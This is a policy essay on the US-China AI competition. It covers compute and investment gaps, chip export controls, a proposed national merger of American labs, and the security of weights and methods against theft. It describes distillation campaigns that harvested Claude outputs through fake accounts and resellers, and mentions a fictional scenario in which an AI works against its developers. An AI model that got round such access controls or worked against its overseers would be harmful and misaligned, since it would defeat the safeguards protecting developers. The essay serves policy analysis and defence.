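The American advantage in resources is much larger. Private investment in AI in 2025 was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of 23 to 1, according to Stanford University's AI Index, as reported in ciw.news' *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S.* The Chinese figure leaves out much of the money from state funds, so the true ratio is smaller. The gap in notable models was much narrower, with 50 from the United States and 30 from China in the same index, according to Caixin Global (2026).

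Shares of the world's compute are harder to establish, because companies keep their chip purchases secret. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Konstantin Pilz and colleagues listed about 500 large AI machines and found roughly three quarters of their computing power in the United States and 15% in China. The list covered only a tenth to a fifth of the world total. It also sorted machines by location, so China's share excludes the many chips that Chinese labs rent abroad.

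Epoch AI's estimates for individual models show a similar imbalance. Moonshot used about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations to train Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025. OpenAI used perhaps 16 times as many for GPT-5, and xAI more than 100 times as many for Grok 4, though Epoch calls both American figures speculative. Yet Kimi K2 Thinking came within two points of Grok 4 on Epoch's index, which suggests that a country can stay close behind with far less compute. Moonshot may have used its chips very efficiently, copied from better models, or both.

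### Chip controls

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Chinese developers adapted, and DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models on the H800, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed to comply with the rules. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, argue that the controls also pushed Chinese developers towards open models. On the code-sharing site GitHub, developers made 0.143 more copies a week of each Chinese language-model project around major American policy announcements, against 0.012 more for each American project. This is a correlation, and Chinese open models were spreading anyway. The figures also don't show how good Chinese models would have been if their makers could have bought the best chips.

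Chinese companies had still been able to rent advanced American chips abroad legally. Since 19 November 2026, a Commerce Department rule has required licences for data centres outside China to supply them with large amounts of computing power from these chips. Moonshot expects the time between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all such access, according to Reuters sources cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Zhipu had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November but may not be able to do so until early 2027 or later.

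*US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Moonshot's next model, Kimi K4, might not appear until the middle of 2027. The company is looking for computing power in Europe, and a person familiar with its operations said that chips inside China could not fill the gap. Anonymous sources gave these accounts within days of the rule taking effect, so they are forecasts.

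Doubling the time between a Chinese lab's releases would less than double its average lag. Suppose the lab is six months behind on the day it releases a model, and American models improve steadily. If it releases a model every six months, its lag grows to twelve months before each release and averages nine. If it releases one every year, the lag grows to eighteen months and averages twelve. The lag for China as a whole would grow by less than that if another Chinese lab released a good model in between, and by more if the chip shortage also made each new model weaker. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, put the possible gap at up to nine months.

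The chip rule is only part of the cause. One source blamed GLM-5.5's delay partly on better safeguards against distillation, which OpenAI and Anthropic had built to protect their products. Faisal reports that Moonshot has responded by distilling Google's and Meta's models instead. The lead may therefore grow in 2027 without any new control over what American labs build or release, and an official who introduced such a control in December 2026 could easily get credit for that growth.

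### Who uses the models

China does much better when measured by use. The most cited figures come from OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to hundreds of competing models and counts the tokens (fragments of words) each one processes. American models' share of this traffic fell from about 70% in the summer of 2025 to about 30% a year later, when Chinese models had passed 60%, according to *The AI 'death zone' is here* (Minevich, 2026). By mid-July Chinese models processed 58% of the tokens that American firms used on OpenRouter. The main reason is price. In June a million tokens of output cost $3.48 from DeepSeek's V4 Pro and $50 from Fable 5, according to Gordon.

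OpenRouter is a poor sample of the world market. It attracts developers who compare prices and switch easily, and it leaves out people who use the ChatGPT or Gemini apps and companies that buy directly from a lab. Token counts also measure volume rather than value. Minevich reports that Anthropic handled about 12% of the tokens on OpenRouter but received about half of the spending. However, OpenRouter also leaves out companies that download a Chinese model and run it on their own machines, so the true Chinese share could be higher or lower than its share on OpenRouter.

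Downloads have been rising for longer. NIST (2025), the agency that houses CAISI, found that downloads of DeepSeek's models grew by nearly 1,000% between January and September 2025, from a low base. According to Minevich, Alibaba's Qwen models have since passed a billion total downloads and replaced Meta's Llama as the most downloaded open family. One company can download a model many times, so there are fewer users than downloads. Jin and colleagues found that American and Chinese researchers work with Chinese open models at similar rates, but that American patents almost never mention these models. They suspect that companies use the models more than they disclose because their lawyers are reluctant to disclose it.

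The House committees reached a similar view after seven months of work, including documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the Cursor coding tool. They found Chinese open-weight models already in wide use across the American economy, often where nobody could trace them, and no American open model that could compete on both price and performance. Three companies are too few to establish how common the use of Chinese models is. The chairmen compared the models to equipment from the Chinese firm Huawei, which Congress set up a $5 billion programme to remove from American phone networks. OpenRouter's figures suggest that customers could replace Chinese models more easily than this comparison implies. American models lost 40 points of market share in a year, and Chinese models could lose that share again, at least among developers who can change supplier with a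 line of code.

### Common errors

Supporters of both governments tend to cite whichever measure suits them. Citing American models' test scores to show that the world relies on American AI confuses capability with use, as does citing OpenRouter usage to show that Chinese models are as capable.

People also keep citing old figures. In April, Mahmood (2026), a witness before the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, cited Epoch AI's estimate of an average American lead of seven months, which was based on models released before the end of 2025. The estimate therefore excludes Kimi K3, which appeared three months after the hearing.

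Percentage gaps between Arena scores can mislead even when they are correct, because the scores have no natural zero. In March China's best model trailed the best American one by 2.7% on Arena, according to ciw.news, and in October China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3% and called it the lowest on record. If Arena added 1,000 points to every model's score, the percentage gap would shrink by about two fifths, although the difference in points would stay the same.

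Scores from different months may not be comparable either. Kimi K2.6 scored 54 on Artificial Analysis's index in the spring, and the much stronger K3.1 Pro scored 46 in October, presumably because the firm had switched to harder tests.

The most serious mistake in judging government control is to treat a model's release date as the date when the lab first had the capability. If officials delay an American model's release by a month, the lead in public products shrinks by a month, and the lab has a month less to sell the model before rivals match it. But the lab's researchers can keep using the model to build the next one, so the lead in capability may not shrink at all.

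## Would pooling the labs' resources speed American progress?

The American lead in released models is only four to eight months, so a one-off gain of half a year would be very valuable. Some analysts think the United States could gain that much by merging the leading labs, or at least their chips and researchers, into a single national project under government direction. They also expect such a project to guard secrets better, which is the main argument of *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025). But a merger could slow research down even if it protected every secret.

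### The proposals

The best-known proposal comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), he predicted that some form of government project would be developing the most powerful AI by 2027 or 2028. He expected the labs to merge more or less voluntarily into a joint venture with the cloud companies and the government, rather than be seized, and to deal with the Pentagon much as Boeing or Lockheed Martin does. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, Congress would provide trillions of dollars, and the project would "use every GPU we can find" (GPUs are the chips that train most AI models).

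The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission gave Congress a more cautious version the same year. Its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) put a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as people at every mental task, first among its 32 recommendations. The commission wanted multiyear contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also wanted orders for what they need to carry a "DX rating", the highest priority under the Defense Production Act. Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the idea, told Axios (2025) that the work would have to go through contracts with AI companies, so his version could leave several labs competing.

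In *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario from 2025, the US government pools most of the country's AI compute in one company. That company, OpenBrain, is two months ahead of China when its researchers begin to suspect that its best AI is working against them. In one of the two endings, OpenBrain switches to a safer but weaker model, and its lead shrinks. To protect the remaining lead, the president uses the Defense Production Act to shut down the projects of five trailing American companies and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI compute rises from 20% to 50%, five times the Chinese project's share. *AI 2027* does not recommend this course. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) thinks the Act, read literally, would let the government monopolise compute in this way, but notes that experts dispute whether it could do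 so without Congress or the courts.

Supporters of pooling expect larger training runs, shared methods, faster access to power and permits, and more time for safety once American labs stop racing each other. Officials could speed up power and permits without a merger by giving five competing labs the same priority, which would move all of them ahead of other industries in the queue for turbines and transformers. A DX rating, the highest US priority for defence orders, would help less with chip supply because it does not bind the Taiwanese factories that make most of the chips.

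### How large a national project could be

*How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025), written for Epoch AI, gives the most detailed estimate. Berg and Ho assumed that the government would combine most private AI compute and invest about $244 billion a year, the same share of national income as the Apollo programme took at its peak. They also assumed that the project would have political support.

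Berg and Ho first estimated how many chips the money would buy, assuming that calculations per dollar improve by 30% a year. If these chips ran for 100 days at 40% of their theoretical speed, they could perform about 1.2 × 10²⁹ calculations in one training run. Extrapolating Nvidia's sales gave a similar result of about 3 × 10²⁹ calculations, using chips equivalent to 27 million H100s. Berg and Ho settled on 2 × 10²⁹ by the end of 2027, which would be about 500 times the largest training run known in mid-2025 and about two years ahead of the normal trend. They thought that combining the compute, without much other help, would bring progress in scale forward by about one year.

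Private companies have since grown towards the same scale. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. OpenAI's compute had been growing about fourfold a year, according to Clawdbytes (2026), a summary of Epoch AI's work. Two more years at that rate would give OpenAI 27 million, as many as Berg and Ho expected the whole national project to have. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about a fifth of the national project's yearly budget (Clawdbytes, 2026).

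In April 2026 OpenAI told investors that it had 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity in 2025, had identified more than 8 and planned to have 30 by 2030, taekim reported in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*. It expected Anthropic to have 7 or 8 gigawatts by the end of 2027. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public (Quartz, 2026), so OpenAI had a reason to make its lead look large. Electricity supply may also prevent OpenAI from growing as fast as it plans.

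Berg and Ho's estimate that their project would need 7.4 gigawatts looks too low. They assumed that chips running at 40% of their theoretical speed would use 40% of their full power, but chips waiting for data still draw a lot of electricity. OpenAI's figures imply about 1.1 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent in 2025. Even if chips become 40% more efficient each year, as Berg and Ho assumed, 27 million H100-equivalents would need about 15 gigawatts.

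Bringing that much power to one place would be harder still. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, the record for power at a single data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. At that pace, growing from 1 gigawatt to 7.4 takes 29 months. Berg and Ho suggested the government could speed this up by giving the project priority for new gas turbines or requisitioning electricity from nearby plants. Priority orders are plausible, but the Defense Production Act no longer allows requisitioning.

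Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expected frontier training to become too expensive for all but the richest companies, and proposed that the United States and its allies share the cost. So far, private investment has kept up with the cost. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found that the largest cloud companies had quadrupled their capital spending since GPT-4's release in 2023. A national project would therefore bid against private buyers for the same chips, unless it took over their orders.

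The labs probably also have enough chips for a larger training run. By Berg and Ho's method, OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 could have performed about 10²⁸ calculations in 100 days. That is over a hundred times Epoch AI's speculative estimate of the calculations used to train GPT-5, which OpenAI had trained earlier with fewer chips. But labs also need their chips for experiments, later rounds of training and serving customers. A much larger run requires a series of trial runs first, and Berg and Ho suspect that GPT-4.5 took longer than OpenAI expected partly because of such steps. Pooling chips would probably help most by letting researchers test more ideas at once.

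### What a merger alone would add

The gain from merging can be expressed as the time that ordinary growth would take to supply the same extra compute. If *m* is the pooled compute divided by the largest lab's own, and *g* is the factor by which that lab's compute grows each year anyway, then

gain in years = ln *m* / ln *g*

If the largest lab holds 40% of the pooled compute, *m* is 1/0.4, or 2.5. (The merger in *AI 2027* has the same multiple.) With the lab's compute growing 4.5-fold a year, the gain is ln 2.5 / ln 4.5, or about 0.6 years. If the merged project then progresses 20% more slowly than the separate labs would have, it loses 0.2 years of progress each year, which cancels the gain after about three years.

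Epoch AI's estimates give a slightly larger gain. Its best guess is that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and that Google DeepMind used slightly under half of Google's total. Epoch AI puts that total at around 5 million, so DeepMind had perhaps 2.4 million. The four labs' pool would then be at most 6.4 million, or 2.67 times DeepMind's share. Adding Meta's lab would raise the multiple somewhat.

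| Compute in the pool | Compared with | Multiple (*m*) | Yearly growth (*g*) | Gain in months | Years until a 20% slowdown cancels it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | Largest lab | 2.50 | 4.5 | 7.3 | 3.0 |
| Four labs | Google DeepMind | 2.67 | 4 | 8.5 | 3.5 |
| Four labs | Google DeepMind | 2.67 | 3 | 10.7 | 4.5 |
| Four labs | Google DeepMind | 2.67 | 2.25 | 14.5 | 6.0 |
| Four labs | OpenAI | 3.76 | 4 | 11.5 | 4.8 |
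| Five largest US cloud companies | Google DeepMind | 5.92 | 4 | 15.4 | 6.4 |

OpenAI's recent growth rate is 4 and the world's is roughly 3, according to Clawdbytes. The lowest rate, 2.25, comes from AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, which projected the world's stock of AI chips to the end of 2027. Slower growth makes a merger more valuable, because a lab that didn't merge would wait longer for the same increase. The 20% slowdown is an assumption, since nobody has merged frontier labs on this scale. A 10% slowdown would take twice as long to cancel the gain, and a 40% slowdown would take half as long.

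The last row is an upper limit. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own 71% of the world's AI compute, or about 14 million H100-equivalents. To use all of it, the government would have to cut off every other customer of these companies.

Even the four labs' compute would be hard to combine. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of their hardware, so a merger would bring in their rental contracts rather than the machines. According to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used*, much of Google's compute is unavailable to DeepMind because Google rents it to other firms or needs it for other work. Most of Google's capacity also comes from chips it designed itself, while most other cloud companies rely mainly on Nvidia's, so engineers would have to adapt each lab's software before it could run well on the others' machines.

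### Algorithms, customers and automated research

The formula treats compute as the only source of progress. But Anthropic had the highest-scoring model in December 2026, although Epoch AI estimated that it had less compute than OpenAI or DeepMind a year earlier. *AI 2027* assumes that about half of normal progress comes from better algorithms. If so, normal progress is twice as fast as compute growth alone would make it, and an 8.5-month gain from pooling chips falls to about four months.

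Sharing methods could restore much of that. If access to one another's unpublished techniques helped the labs as much as a doubling of compute, the total gain would be about seven months. The access could easily help less, because some of these techniques have probably already spread as researchers change employers and talk to friends at other labs.

Disruption would reduce the gain. Staff would need security clearances, managers would have to choose between competing designs, and some companies might go to court. If these disruptions delayed progress by six months, little more than one month of the seven-month gain would remain, and a 20% slowdown would eliminate that within another six months.

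A national project could free more chips for research by dropping its customers. If half the pooled chips were serving users, dropping those users would double the project's research compute, which by the simple formula is worth another six months at fourfold growth. But customers pay for much of the next generation of chips, and *The Epoch Brief* reported that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. Cutting off customers would also mean giving up foreign use of American models.

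AI that speeds up AI research could make a merger either less or more valuable. If it doubled the pace of all progress, a merger that would have saved eight months would save only four. But a project with more chips could run more automated researchers and more of their experiments, so it might keep improving faster than a single lab rather than get a one-off boost. In *AI 2027*, automated researchers make algorithms improve ten times as fast by June 2027, and a shortage of compute then holds them back. Someone who expects this within a year or two has a much better reason to favour merging than the table suggests.

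### Competition between American labs

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, weighs the extra compute from pooling against bureaucracy and a loss of innovation. Separate labs can pursue different ideas, and if one chooses badly, only that lab falls behind. They also have a strong incentive to sell better models sooner, to more people and at lower prices. Forethought found it unclear whether the drawbacks of pooling would outweigh the benefit.

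Merging the labs could commit the project to one design too early. Google climbed from tenth to third place on Artificial Analysis's index between September and November 2026. If officials had merged the labs in September, they would probably have built the project around OpenAI's or Anthropic's methods, and might have broken up the Google team that was about to catch up. However, one recovery is not enough to determine how much competition speeds up research, and Google might have recovered sooner with access to its rivals' techniques.

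Compute may become more concentrated even if the government doesn't merge the labs. Clawdbytes calculates that if OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute quadruples every year while the world's triples, their combined share will reach about 80% within five years. That would bring many of the benefits of scale and still leave two competitors. The trend is unlikely to last that long, because Google and Meta want the same chips. Forethought doubts that rising costs must end in a single project, because two developers can split the market and both cover their costs if revenue is more than twice the cost of developing a model.

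Supporters of a merger reply that competition makes it harder for labs to put safety first. Aschenbrenner wanted the option to "spend some of our lead" on solving safety problems, and argued that rival labs could not easily agree to slow down together. A lab that stops for three months to investigate a worrying test result may lose customers to one that does not. He thought ordinary regulation would be too slow once the situation changed every week, and that a single chain of command could better decide whether to delay. He admitted he was not confident that a government project would handle such decisions well.

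Forethought accepts that a single project would reduce racing between American companies, but perhaps not by much. Teams inside it could still compete for chips and promotion, and regulation could restrain racing between separate labs. Competition can also improve safety, since labs have reason to look for faults in one another's models and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible. A larger lead over China would give the United States more time to pause, but if Congress had funded the project to beat China, the project's leaders would find a pause hard to defend.

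Forethought tentatively opposed merging the labs, mainly because a single project closely tied to the White House would concentrate too much power. This serious objection concerns American democracy more than the contest with China. Forethought thought a merger would make little difference to whether the United States reached AGI first, because China would probably speed up in response. It listed ways this could be wrong, including that China might lack the compute to keep up. The November 2026 rule on renting American chips abroad makes such a shortage more likely than it was in 2024. Barnett and Scher oppose a national project as too dangerous, but accept that bringing the labs together could speed it up and extend its lead.

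Some designs for a merged project would keep part of the competition. Hastings-Woodhouse, who takes no side on merging, suggests a separate team for each approach to safety research, checkpoints before each new stage of development, and a board empowered by Congress to block the training of new models. These checks would, by design, use up some of the time gained by merging. Researchers working on the models' basic design would need similar independence, and their own share of the chips, to keep the project from relying on a single idea.

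A later Forethought note tentatively favours an international project. In Belfield's allied version, several governments would share the costs and decisions, but he considers it less feasible than a private or purely national effort. He compares it to the F-35 fighter, which the United States developed with allies and which became notorious for delays and cost overruns.

Forethought also describes a narrower project that would do only safety testing and the first, most expensive stage of training. It would then give several private companies access to models close to the frontier, which they would adapt and sell. This would pool compute where scale matters most and preserve competition over products and prices. But a single organisation would still choose the design of the underlying model, and its mistakes would affect every company that used the model.

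## Would control keep American advances from rivals?

Merging the labs would gain the United States little if China could copy whatever the merged project built. Supporters of government control argue that private labs cannot protect their work from a hostile state, so any lead is soon lost. A rival can obtain an American advance by stealing a model's weights, learning the unpublished methods behind it, training another model on its public outputs (distillation), or hiring people who worked on it. Stealing the weights would do the most immediate damage, but most publicly documented losses come from distillation.

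### Stolen weights

The research organisation RAND (2024) focused on weights because a thief who has them needs only enough chips to run the model and a description of its design, which the weights may partly reveal. The defender's main advantage is that the files are large, often terabytes, so a lab can make them slow to steal by capping how fast data leaves its machines. At one megabit per second, a two-terabyte file would take about six months to copy.

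RAND counted one known leak of a leading model, and arguably a second. In March 2023 someone posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA online after Meta had shared them with approved researchers. In January 2024 the head of Mistral confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked one of its models. Both leaks began with copies the companies had handed over, so no break-in was needed. No foreign state is publicly known to have stolen the weights of a leading closed American model. This is weak reassurance, since a skilled thief may go unnoticed and a lab that discovers a theft has commercial reasons to keep quiet.

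RAND also defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the attacker that a lab's defences should be able to stop.

| Level | Attacker | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
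| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

In May 2025, Thiergart (2025) estimated in *Security* that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, while a few were perhaps starting on parts of SL4 and some were well below the rest. This was her impression from working with the labs as co-leader of the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit effort to make the highest level achievable. If she was right, a determined Chinese operation could probably have stolen from any of them.

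At least one lab has since tightened its defences. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a company-wide effort that began in April, when Mythos had become an obvious target. The company cut the number of people and programs with standing access to systems holding weights, and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and paused most new product features. Most teams finished by early summer. Anthropic did not say which of RAND's levels this reached. The effort shows that a private lab will give up some speed for security once it feels threatened, although Anthropic waited until it had a model worth stealing.

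SL5 would be far more demanding. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft from March 2026, proposes a network with no connection to the outside world. Weights would stay in sealed enclaves, each inside a single building, with a physical limit on how much data could leave. Staff would be interviewed and monitored, and nobody could enter the most sensitive areas alone. The AI chips would need security features that current products lack and that take years to develop. The task force wants labs to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to do so.

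The draft does not estimate the total cost. If such measures added 1% to the $50 billion that OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026, they would cost $500 million. The loss of speed could matter more. Customers could not reach a model on a sealed network, so a lab would have to sell a different model or keep a less protected copy. Thiergart and colleagues also warn that training one model across several sites may be infeasible under their rules. That would be a problem for a merged national project, whose main advantage would be a huge pool of chips spread over many data centres.

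A rough calculation shows when such security is worth a slowdown. If it slows American progress by a fraction *s*, the country loses 12*s* months of its lead each year. If the lead is *L* months, a successful theft eliminates all of it. The security therefore pays for itself if it reduces the yearly chance of theft by more than

12*s* / *L*

If America has a six-month lead, government control that slows its labs by 20% is worthwhile only if it also cuts the yearly chance of theft by more than 40 percentage points, for example from 50% to under 10%. For a 5% slowdown, the threshold is 10 points. Theft would do more harm than the formula assumes if the stolen model can attack American networks or speed up Chinese research, and less if China lacks the chips to use the model widely.

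### Stolen methods

Methods are harder to guard than weights because a researcher can explain a good one in a conversation. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), notes that better methods halved the compute needed for a given performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, stealing a year's worth of methods would help a rival almost as much as tripling its compute. The study identifies 44 ways methods can leak. Experts consulted for the study thought that human spying and careless staff were highly feasible routes for every class of attacker, including amateurs.

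In the clearest known case, Google engineer Linwei Ding copied thousands of pages about the company's AI chips and data-centre systems to a personal account while secretly working with Chinese technology companies. A federal jury convicted Ding of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. The copying went on for about a year, although Google was supposedly among the best-protected companies. But the files were about the machines that train models, and the case does not show that any Chinese lab used the files to improve a model.

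Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think companies can reach the first three of five security levels for protecting methods with ordinary corporate measures. The top two would require isolated buildings, government-standard vetting, and limits on where researchers travel and whom they talk to. Companies may need the government's help with some of this. Protecting methods would probably reduce productivity more than protecting weights, because a lab can secure a file without stopping its researchers from discussing their work with each other.

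### Staff who leave

People can also take knowledge abroad legally. Wu Yonghui left Google for ByteDance in early 2025 to lead basic AI research, and Tencent made Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher, its chief AI scientist that December. Neither move is evidence of theft, and outsiders cannot tell how much of the two companies' later progress came from knowledge gained in America.

Private employers have few ways to prevent such moves. California courts generally refuse to enforce agreements not to work for a competitor, and a trade-secret suit requires proof that someone took something specific. Government control could do more, because people who handle classified information accept a lifelong duty of secrecy backed by criminal law. Export rules can also keep certain methods from foreign staff. Both restrictions would make American labs less attractive to some of the researchers they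 need. Thiergart also thought official clearances were already too slow for the industry.

### Distillation

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the labs used resellers that ran large networks of fake accounts. MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. Just Security reports that OpenAI told the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's restrictions.

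Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) made larger accusations against seven Chinese companies. It gave these counts for five of them:

| Developer | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
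| Zhipu | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

Anthropic also reported that SenseTime had bought transcripts from data vendors and that MiniMax had set up a resale service through a shell company. Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude, presented Claude's answers as their own models' output, and kept the exchanges for training.

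These accusations come from Anthropic, a competitor that has long campaigned for stricter export controls on China. But its account is detailed, names the models that the labs copied from, and fits OpenAI's complaint. The number of exchanges is a poor measure of how much ability the Chinese models gained. An experiment reported in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026) gives a better indication. Anthropic trained one model on Claude's full written reasoning and another only on summaries of it. The first scored 80.4% on a standard programming test, and the second scored 71.8%. Hiding the full reasoning therefore made the copy worse, but it could still program well.

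Private defences have improved quickly. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates that new measures cut the data distillers harvested by 90 to 99 percent. It calls this early evidence, and distillers may adapt. The company also gave up what it called meaningful revenue, since distillers pay for the answers they copy.

One lab's defences can send copiers to another lab. Anthropic reported that Zhipu gave up trying to copy Fable's hacking skills and switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American lab's best model because their safeguards were weaker. According to 许, Anthropic has warned that its own efforts could achieve nothing if copiers can turn to less protected models. A lab that spends nothing on defence keeps the money copiers pay it while the whole country bears the loss, so there is a good case for a minimum standard that binds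 every lab.

Blocking questions about hacking is not enough to stop rivals from copying a model's cyber abilities. In Anthropic's research, models distilled from a frontier model's general reasoning could help with dangerous cyber tasks even when the copied exchanges contained little about hacking. Restricting access works better. Anthropic saw no distillation attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which it offered only to selected users, but a lab that restricted every model this way would lose most of its customers.

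### The threat of sanctions and China's reply

On 21 July 2026, days after Moonshot released Kimi K3, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened to sanction Chinese model makers, according to SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* (2026). The Chinese trade site CBINEWS's *美威胁制裁中国AI模型厂商* (2026) reported that he told Fox Business the White House would examine whether the makers of leading Chinese open-weight models had stolen American intellectual property. He added that the administration supported open models but could punish theft.

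The three companies accused in February had not responded publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. According to China Daily's *US warned over AI sanctions threat* (2026), China's Commerce Ministry answered Bessent on 27 July, calling the American approach "AI hegemony" and the accusations baseless. It promised countermeasures if the United States harmed China's interests. The ministry argued that Chinese models were released at about the same time as leading American ones and that many American companies distilled Chinese models themselves. It also cited nearly 200 American startups that had asked Washington not to cut off their access to Chinese open models.

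The argument about timing is weak, because a lab can copy from a new model within a day of its release. The charge of a double standard is stronger, because distillation is common everywhere and courts have not settled whether copying a model's answers is theft of intellectual property. But a developer who publishes a model's weights under a permissive licence has usually allowed others to build on it, whereas Anthropic's complaint is about false identities, stolen payment cards and broken terms of service. The ministry's reply does not address the alleged fraud.

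Zhou (2026) reported in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that by mid-October Washington had not put any Chinese model company on the Entity List over distillation. The list names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American technology. SenseTime had been on it since 2019 and Zhipu since January 2025, both for other reasons, yet Anthropic accuses both of distilling its models. Financial sanctions would be harsher, but they would not stop a company from using a reseller to hide its identity.

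### Governments leak too

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, had armed guards, censored mail and strict limits on what each worker could know, but Soviet intelligence still had several sources inside it. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, gave a courier a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945, before the first test. Theodore Hall, an American physicist, independently passed on information about the same bomb, and David Greenglass, an American army machinist, supplied sketches of parts.

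The Soviet Union tested a close copy of the American bomb on 29 August 1949, about four years earlier than the CIA had thought most likely. Historians usually estimate that espionage saved it a year or two. Fuchs confessed in January 1950 and served nine years in prison, while prosecutors never charged Hall. Greenglass's testimony helped convict Julius and Ethel Rosenberg, who were executed in 1953. A ban on foreign staff would have excluded Fuchs, but not Hall or Greenglass.

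After stealing the bomb's blueprints, the Soviet Union still had to find uranium and build reactors, much as a Chinese lab with stolen American methods would still need chips. Stolen weights would be more useful than the blueprints were, because they are the finished product.

In April 2015, the Office of Personnel Management, which then handled most federal background checks, discovered that it had been hacked. The hackers had taken background-check records on 21.5 million people, including details of their finances, drug use and foreign contacts, along with 5.6 million sets of fingerprints. American officials blamed China, and the CIA reportedly withdrew officers from the Beijing embassy because the records could expose them. If the government vetted every AI researcher, it would create a similar set of records, detailing the weaknesses of the people foreign spies would most like to recruit.

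Whether one merged project would be safer than several labs depends on how well it was protected. Suppose each of four labs had a 20% chance a year of losing its weights, independently of the others. The chance that at least one did so would be 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%. A merged project with a lower chance than that would be less likely to suffer a theft, which matters because China needs only one good model. But a theft from the merged project could reveal every lab's methods. The 59% would also be lower if the labs' risks were linked, for example by a flaw in software they all use, and this would weaken the case for merging.

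A single project would also be an easier target for sabotage. Thiergart argues that rivals will have more reason to wreck each other's work as AI begins to automate AI research. If there were several labs, an attack that disabled one would leave the others working.

Secrecy cannot protect what is already public. Google researchers published the design behind today's language models in 2017, and DeepSeek has published many of its own methods. Chinese labs also have enough skilled researchers to find many improvements themselves. Because some Chinese progress depends on copying, perfect secrecy from now on would probably lengthen the American lead, but nobody knows by how much.

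### What ownership would add

RAND's studies strongly support government help but not government ownership. Hastings-Woodhouse cites RAND's finding that labs may need government help to stop a determined state. Thiergart and colleagues think vetting is the most likely gap, and suggest classified contracts, shared intelligence or new legal powers. Weapons manufacturers already work under such arrangements and remain private.

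In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) compared four approaches, none of which involves government ownership. They expected mandatory standards to achieve the most security, because Congress could give inspectors power over every high-risk developer and let government hackers test the labs' defences. Such standards would also impose the highest costs. Security conditions on federal contracts would bind only companies that wanted the work, and would have little influence over a supplier that the Pentagon had already excluded. Mitch and colleagues thought an industry certificate would be weaker still, and that purely voluntary cooperation would help only in some areas.

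A common standard against distillation could require all labs to check the identity of heavy users, hide their models' full reasoning and share the details of suspicious accounts. To protect weights, the government could warn labs about specific spies and help pay for secure buildings. Thiergart suggests offering cheaper power or exemptions from building rules to labs that reach a high security level. Methods and departing staff are harder to control, but a government that owned the labs would have the same difficulty in stopping people from talking.

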